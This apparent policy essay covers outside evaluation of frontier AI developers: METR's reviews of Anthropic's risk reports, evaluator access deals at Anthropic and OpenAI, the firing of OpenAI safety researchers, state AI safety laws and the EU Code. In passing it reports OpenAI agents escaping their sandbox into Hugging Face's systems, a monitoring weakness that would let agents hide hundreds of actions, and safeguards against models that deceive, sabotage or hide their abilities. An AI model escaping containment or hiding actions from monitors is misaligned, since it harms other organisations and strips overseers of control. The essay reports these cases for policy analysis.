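METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. For a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees. For Anthropic's February 2026 report, it received the text with five passages withheld from the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, then published a second review that accounted for the changes Anthropic was making. So an outside review can improve a risk assessment even when the reviewer can't block anything.

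Anthropic's August report covered February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security researcher's blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its best models now did so well on its tests that the tests were no longer informative.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold for automated research, though Anthropic had said they had not. The threshold is only an early warning, so crossing it does no harm by itself.

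The threshold is a doubling in the speed of progress. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate just below two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It had much the same numbers as Anthropic, but suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

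If errors in either direction were equally likely, an estimate of 1.97 would mean a nearly 50% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic had reasons to put the chance lower, perhaps at 30% or 40%, so it concluded that the figure was probably below the threshold. METR concluded that it might well be above it. Both conclusions can be correct, but they call for different responses. A threshold meant to give early warning isn't much use if the company waits until a crossing is more likely than not. Under the rule for doubtful cases that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, a figure this close would probably have required stronger protections.

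Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further than METR's official review and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Anthropic's announcement five days after the review supports METR's doubts, although it concerned the company's research in the autumn, not the mid-July models.

#### What METR saw

METR published a second, longer study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. According to METR's description of the limits, quoted in Mowshowitz's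 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused to share information in a few cases. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The evidence they could publish is mainly a composite of many benchmark scores. On that measure, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress had been understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks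 than its rivals'.

The access also meant that METR did not have to rely on weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run. Because it had the training records, METR could also confidently rule out the simplest alternative explanation for the acceleration, that Anthropic had started to increase its computing power faster. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

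#### What METR could publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's work. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they covered. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

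McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reprinted. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

The second reason is a good one if the missing pages explain which methods sped up the research. But an outsider can't tell how many of those pages do, and the redactions protect Anthropic's lead whether or not they protect anyone's safety. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which could let people who aren't competing with Anthropic read the full report without making it public.

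METR's lighter review of the same Risk Report's section on misalignment was published with less difficulty. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They probably had little information that a competitor could use. Reviewers who see more of a developer's research will find more important information, but also more that they can't publish.

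A few weeks before the November reports, Cotra argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that evaluators should aim to publish evidence, not only verdicts. She writes that developers' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, so an evaluator who merely endorses one adds little. Published evidence would let rival companies copy methods that work and let outside scientists form their own views. It would also show whether the evaluator did a good job, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra's example is METR's August report on the Hugging Face break-in, where she says readers could judge the evidence almost as well as she could. Readers of the November study were much less able to judge its evidence.

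Outside checks are also slow. METR published its verdict on the mid-July models 16 weeks later. By then, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen. Brinsa points out that if each model helps build the next, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure.

### Evaluators inside the companies

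On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company laptops, office space and access to its internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The November study had begun well before this and ran separately. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, has similar publication rights and works much as an employee would.

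OpenAI has been moving in the same direction with more restrictions. In a pilot during the summer, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research examined the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, and Mowshowitz sets out their terms. The arrangements differ a great deal:

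| Evaluator | Access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to employees' | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | One researcher each, accompanied on site | Broad summary; no right to disclose redactions |
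| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests | No results on models used only internally |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous report, and Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the current report. Under METR's terms, Anthropic can withhold customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Withholding model designs could matter because a design change may make a model more dangerous or harder to monitor.

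People inside a company can find things that no published document would contain. The researchers in OpenAI's summer pilot found several new weaknesses in its monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that banks have teams of inspectors, rotating staff and decades of practice, while six people reading everything that an AI company produces will spend most of their time trying to keep up. He would still rather have the arrangement than not. The comparison also fails because a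 bank, unlike Anthropic, can't dismiss its inspectors.

OpenAI's agreements don't give evaluators the employee-level access that Altman had promised. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and can speak to only some of its staff. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but its first assignment covers a single, very large reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which he considers the main job of an evaluator inside a company.

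The agreements are pilots, so their scope may grow. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement on a second, broader assessment of monitoring, and Transluce expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with access to more models.

### The White House agreement

OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way to keep commitments it had made to the White House. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an agreement with the White House to carry out independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Amazon and Microsoft, which also have safety frameworks, are not on that list.

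No federal AI law backs the agreement, so a company that ignored it would probably risk the government's displeasure and some embarrassment, but not a fine. OpenAI says its four pilots satisfy the agreement, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausibly right. If so, a company can comply with assessments that last a few months and whose scope it has negotiated itself.

The federal government also has its own voluntary framework for vetting the most advanced models before release, which supports Trump's executive order of 2 June. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but had no plans to publish it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*,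 2026). As long as the criteria stay secret, a company can announce that its model went through federal vetting, but outsiders cannot tell how much the vetting involved.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn much of what they know from employees who explain a developer's records. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had been central to investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which had published its own report on the break-in with Redwood Research on 26 August.

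The researchers gave their accounts on 8 October. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told he was being fired for the way he communicated with METR, but got no details and nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents are thinking. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

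OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the allegation was about sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The next day, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They also insisted that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

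The two sides therefore agree that the handling of information was an issue, and contact with an outside safety organisation appears in both the researchers' accounts and the Journal's reporting. They disagree about whether the researchers broke any rules and whether that was the real reason. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping an employment matter private, but because it has not said what the further breach was, nobody outside can test its account. The researchers can report what their managers told them but can't prove what the managers were thinking.

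Whoever is right, the dismissals are likely to reduce what evaluators learn, because employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired have good reason to say less in the next one. Clear written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the company's secrets and its employees. A few days after the researchers went public, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

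OpenAI's November terms are more cautious. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This stops Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding as fact, but it also lets OpenAI decide first whether to confirm what employees say about its conduct.

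### How independent are the evaluators?

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. By contrast, commercial certifiers such as Schellman are paid by the clients they audit, and experiments in other industries suggest that who pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research.

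METR depends on the companies mainly for access. A developer can't make METR change a conclusion, but it can decline the next review or agree to a narrower one. So far METR has not obviously held back. It criticised Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic gave it much deeper access in August. OpenAI signed a new agreement with it three months after the Hugging Face report. This record is encouraging, but both companies want a reputation for safety. It is little evidence about companies that would rather not be examined, since they don't have to agree to a review.

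The field is also so small that the same people appear in several roles. METR now reviews the kind of policy that it designed with help from Karnofsky, who has since moved to Anthropic. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Evaluators need this experience to understand what they are evaluating, but people who know each other well may also share blind spots. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, and Business Standard describes the shortage of qualified evaluators as its most immediate concern. AI companies recruit from the same pool. If all six signatories of the White House agreement wanted a team like the one at Anthropic, they would need 36 people with rare skills, and each company would want people it could trust not to share its secrets with the other five.

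Evaluators currently negotiate their access and scope separately with each company, and the word "independent" covers everything from reading one chapter to spending months inside the company. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants common standards for audits of frontier developers and does not aim to do the audits itself. In January 2026 it proposed four "AI assurance levels", which rise as auditors get deeper access and have to take less on trust from the company. Such a scale would be useful in Illinois, where a new law requires outside audits. It would also stop a developer from describing a six-week look at one set of tests in the same terms as an audit of its whole safety programme.

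## What happens when laws build on the developers' frameworks?

Three US states now require frontier developers to have a safety framework. California acted first, followed by New York and Illinois. The European Union reaches a similar result through a code of practice. The state laws let developers write most of the rules themselves, but the state can take a developer to court and punish it for breaking them.

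### The four sets of rules

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

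A company of that size must publish a framework that covers ten topics. The topics listed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* include thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection of model weights and risks from models that only employees use. The company must "write, implement, comply with" the framework. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. Because of the duty to comply, the state attorney general can now seek up to $1 million per violation.

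SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose some information. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. It may change its framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following its framework, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

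Members of the public can't sue over a broken framework. Employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting catastrophic risks, but only if they reported to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power over the problem. Reports to outside evaluators such as METR aren't protected, so the law offers little help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals.

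Earlier versions of the bill went further. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

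Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. From January 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days for most incidents. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

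Illinois revived the requirement for outside audits that California had dropped. Its House passed SB 315 on 27 May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Published Its AI Governance Framework Before the Laws Required It*. By October it was one of the three enacted state laws compared in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The CCIA, a technology trade association, objected that no credible audit industry exists. The shortage of qualified evaluators supports that objection, although a legal duty to hire auditors should encourage more to set up.

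The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets duties that don't depend on a company's own promises. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they meet these duties. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both.

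| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main addition to the company's framework |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A legal duty to follow the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; starts on 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; a state office |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Outside audits |
| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; the Act's duties enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Measurable risk tiers; full reports to the regulator |

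The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's duties on these models, and the postponement of the high-risk rules did not change the August start of enforcement. The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million (3%), hundreds of times what California can seek for a single violation.

### Why developers keep two documents

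Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. Each company kept its older, voluntary policy alongside the new document.

OpenAI keeps two frameworks partly for practical reasons. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California's law and the public summary of the framework the EU Code requires. Both sets of rules define the risks they cover and use computing power to determine which models they apply to. OpenAI wants to be free to use other definitions in its Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the place for practices that go beyond the law.

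The arrangement also limits the company's legal exposure. Once a state can punish a developer for breaking its framework, every ambitious promise in it becomes a legal risk. For example, if Anthropic's promise about delaying models when it is ahead were in an enforceable document, it could result in a lawsuit over what counts as a clear lead. In a reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei defended the Frontier Compliance Framework as necessary for flexibility.

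Calvin had called that document a weaker alternative to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. SB 53 requires companies to address internal use, but a company can describe its approach without committing itself to much. Anthropic's voluntary policy, by contrast, sets a 30-day deadline for reporting on riskier internal models.

In other areas, the legal documents cover more than the voluntary frameworks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger in April 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework covers "harmful manipulation", including election interference, because the EU Code requires signatories to assess it. However, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, has set no tiers for this risk and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Anthropic's compliance document covers cyberattacks, for which its voluntary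 policy has no threshold. OpenAI's legal document also contains no competitor clause.

OpenAI's legal document and its Preparedness Framework define some dangers in almost the same words. The second of the legal document's three biological tiers makes the same comparison with the tools of 2021 as the Preparedness Framework's High threshold. But the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical, while the legal document attaches no particular safeguard to any tier. In the legal document, OpenAI says that it applies "appropriate" measures and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The legal document mainly covers released models, and covers internal ones only "in some cases".

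Where a promise appears therefore affects what a government can do about it:

| Promise | Where it appears | If the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will publish reasons for material changes within 30 days | Legal document, and SB 53 itself | California can seek a fine, and the date is easy to check |
| OpenAI won't deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk | Legal document | California can seek a fine, but must dispute OpenAI's judgment |
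| OpenAI "may" consult outside experts | Legal document | There is nothing to break |
| OpenAI will add safeguards while developing a Critical model | Preparedness Framework | California probably has no direct claim under SB 53 |
| Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead | Responsible Scaling Policy | California probably has no direct claim under SB 53 |

Even the last two promises have some legal weight. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers whatever a developer tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic claimed to have followed its voluntary policy when it hadn't, California could act on the false claim. The line between the legal and voluntary documents is also unclear. OpenAI's legal document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs releases, so the state could argue that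 OpenAI must follow that appendix too.

### A precise promise and a vague one

Suppose two developers, Exact and Loose, each use a filter to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. In its framework, Exact promises that its filter will block at least 99% of a set of 10,000 dangerous requests before any release. Loose promises "appropriate safeguards, proportionate to the risk" in its own. Both rush a release, and both filters block only 93% of the 10,000 requests. Each company's model answers 700 of them, although Exact had promised to let through no more than 100.

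California's attorney general can compare 93% with 99% and seek up to $1 million from Exact. To win against Loose, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that 93% was not appropriate. Loose could answer that it also monitors accounts, that a stricter filter would block medical researchers, and that no official standard sets a number. If Loose had told the public that it followed its framework, the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect it. Both companies created the same danger, but the state can easily punish only the one that made a specific promise.

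If Exact releases four models a year and thinks it has a 10% chance of missing its target each time, it can expect to pay up to $400,000 a year in fines (4 × 0.1 × $1 million). It can avoid these fines by replacing its 99% target with "appropriate safeguards". SB 53 requires Exact to justify the change, but the deadline is late enough that Exact could arguably change its framework on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the new text and its reasons on 31 March.

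The fine alone is unlikely to decide how precise companies make their promises, because one million dollars is less than 0.2% of the revenue of even the smallest company that must have a framework. An official finding that a company broke a safety law would probably hurt more, especially with business customers. Some of those customers may prefer a supplier whose promises they can check, which gives Exact a reason to keep its number. OpenAI's legal document tends to use words like "appropriate" and "may", but its older voluntary policy also relied on vague words, so the law may not be the cause.

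#### How minimum requirements help

A law can make vagueness less of an advantage by specifying what every framework must contain. If California required only "a safety framework", Loose could comply by publishing a page of general aims. SB 53 requires it to describe its thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors, and to publish a summary of its test results with each new model. If Loose reports the 93%, journalists and customers can compare it with Exact's figure. But California requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and OpenAI covers outside expertise partly by writing that it "may solicit and obtain input".

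Signatories of the EU Code have to be more specific. They must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. They must also leave a safety margin and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories must normally use independent outside evaluators, so this applies to OpenAI in Europe even though its framework says only that it "may" use them. The AI Office receives the full framework and a report on each model, while the public may see only summaries.

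The AI Act's own duty to reduce systemic risk matters even more in this example, because it applies whatever a company has promised. The AI Office could ask both developers whether a 93% filter is good enough. It could also use Exact's promise against Loose, because rivals will find 93% harder to defend once one developer shows that 99% is achievable.

An auditor in Illinois could easily check whether Exact had met its target. At Loose, the auditor could check that somebody had considered which safeguards were appropriate and recorded the reasons, much as auditors do when certifying companies to ISO/IEC 42001. A legal minimum of, say, 95% would apply to both companies. To write one, officials would need a set of test requests that developers couldn't train on and some evidence of how much danger remains at 95%.

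### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute of this kind arose about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was its first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

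OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the extra safeguards only when strong hacking ability came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, although the company conceded it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

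The Midas Project doubted that finding because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Calvin, general counsel at the campaign group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of developers.

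OpenAI's interpretation has some logic, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But the company settled the ambiguity in its own favour in a document it released with the model. It could instead have amended the framework beforehand and published its reasons, as SB 53 allows. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

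The same complaint would be harder to bring now. OpenAI has since named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's law. That document describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except those on self-improvement, and does not tie the disputed safeguards to any of them.

### The break-in that SB 53 missed

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. California could have brought both without SB 53, because they rest on general laws.

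SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the break-in. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law's reporting duty mainly covers incidents that injure or kill somebody or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The exclusion spares developers from reporting every model that misbehaves in a controlled trial, but it makes much less sense once a model has left the test and entered another company's systems.

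The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

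The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. It would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach the maximum that SB 53 allows for a single violation. It is also asking the court for orders that could change how OpenAI tests its models, and those orders may matter more than the money.

The case also affects the value of keeping two documents. If California wins on the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its testing, developers will know that their safety statements can have legal consequences wherever they publish them. That will give them a reason to keep their promises, but also another reason to word them vaguely.

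Federal officials may use older laws in the same way. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports in the autumn that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

### Do regulators learn from developers or defer to them?

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way for the state to learn. Regulating early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law as a way out of this dilemma. Companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them design their precautions while it collects evidence about the results and builds its own ability to check them. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the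 government gets enough information about serious incidents.

One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the report has joined OpenAI. Another co-author now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' confidential summaries. These ties, like those of the outside evaluators, help regulators learn quickly but may lead them to share the companies' assumptions.

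OpenAI's behaviour after the break-in fits this optimistic view. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, in August 2026 the company asked the state to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Legislators would have struggled to write such a specific rule in 2025, before an incident had shown the need for it.

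Critics think that companies are writing their own rules. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, then asked for stricter rules a year later, once it had started paying for the safeguards they would require. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said such rules could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself warned in 2025 that small companies couldn't absorb compliance costs as easily as large ones.

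Kimura also thinks the safeguards may be necessary. SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its heaviest duties, so the moat would matter most if California extended those duties to smaller developers.

### Plans to replace the state laws

The companies' federal proposals are a harder test of the optimistic view, because some of them would stop states from experimenting. Under *preemption*, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a federal minimum, which lets states add stricter rules, or a maximum, which doesn't.

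On 2 June 2026 OpenAI proposed a national system based on the three state laws. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) argues that the states had begun to agree on an approach the federal government should build on. According to an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, the plan would write the states' approach into federal law and preempt the states. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have to evaluate the riskiest models before release, but it couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline.

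The analysis focuses on the order in which these parts would take effect. Congress can override state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but many of the federal duties depend on tests, definitions and qualified assessors that don't exist yet. If Congress passed such a law in mid-2027 and CAISI needed two years to prepare, then from mid-2027 to mid-2029 developers would be free of the state laws but not yet subject to full federal evaluations. Europe's delays in producing standards suggest that two years is not a pessimistic guess.

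Congress could shorten the gap by copying the duty to publish and follow a framework into federal law at once, since that duty needs no new science. It could also keep each state rule in force until its federal replacement was working. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to examine, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry would.

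Anthropic's public proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would give the government more power. It suggested a testing system modelled on aviation, in which officials could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. But Anthropic's leaked draft bill seemed to take the opposite approach. Calvin criticised it for overriding state law and thought some of its wording appeared intended to stop states from blocking dangerous releases. Mowshowitz describes the bill as a variation on an existing proposal called the Frontier Act, stronger in some parts and weaker in others.

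Congress has not passed any of these plans. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a draft called the Great American AI Act in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. The states' rules could weaken even without a new federal law, if the Justice Department succeeds in the court challenges that President Trump ordered.

Companies have a reasonable argument for a single national law. If every state wrote its own definitions and deadlines, developers would spend money on paperwork that made no model safer. But so far the three state laws are similar, and OpenAI uses one document of about 20 pages to meet California's requirements and provide the public summary required by the EU Code. The differences between the state laws could also produce useful evidence. Illinois can find out whether outside audits catch what companies miss, and New York can find out whether developers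 can report incidents within 72 hours. If Congress set a ceiling on state requirements now, it would override New York's law before, or soon after, the first reports under it arrived.

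## How well has self-regulation worked in other industries?

It will take years to learn whether the state laws on frontier AI work. Older industries have used similar arrangements for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. American chemical companies made safety promises with no penalty for breaking them. American nuclear operators inspect one another, with backing from a regulator and insurers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed who paid the auditors of polluting factories and measured the effects on the audits and pollution.

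### Promises without penalties in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

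Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 practices. They required companies to have certain routines but did not limit how much they could pollute. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but could do so by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each year the chief executive signed the company's self-assessment of its progress. The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but it had never done so. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, since it limits the penalties that competitors may impose on one another.

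The programme could still have worked, because executives might have been embarrassed to lag behind their peers, and well-run companies could teach the others to cut pollution cheaply. But a dirty company could also join for the good name and change nothing. King and Lenox (2000) tested these predictions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using the toxic emissions reports that US law requires factories to file. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

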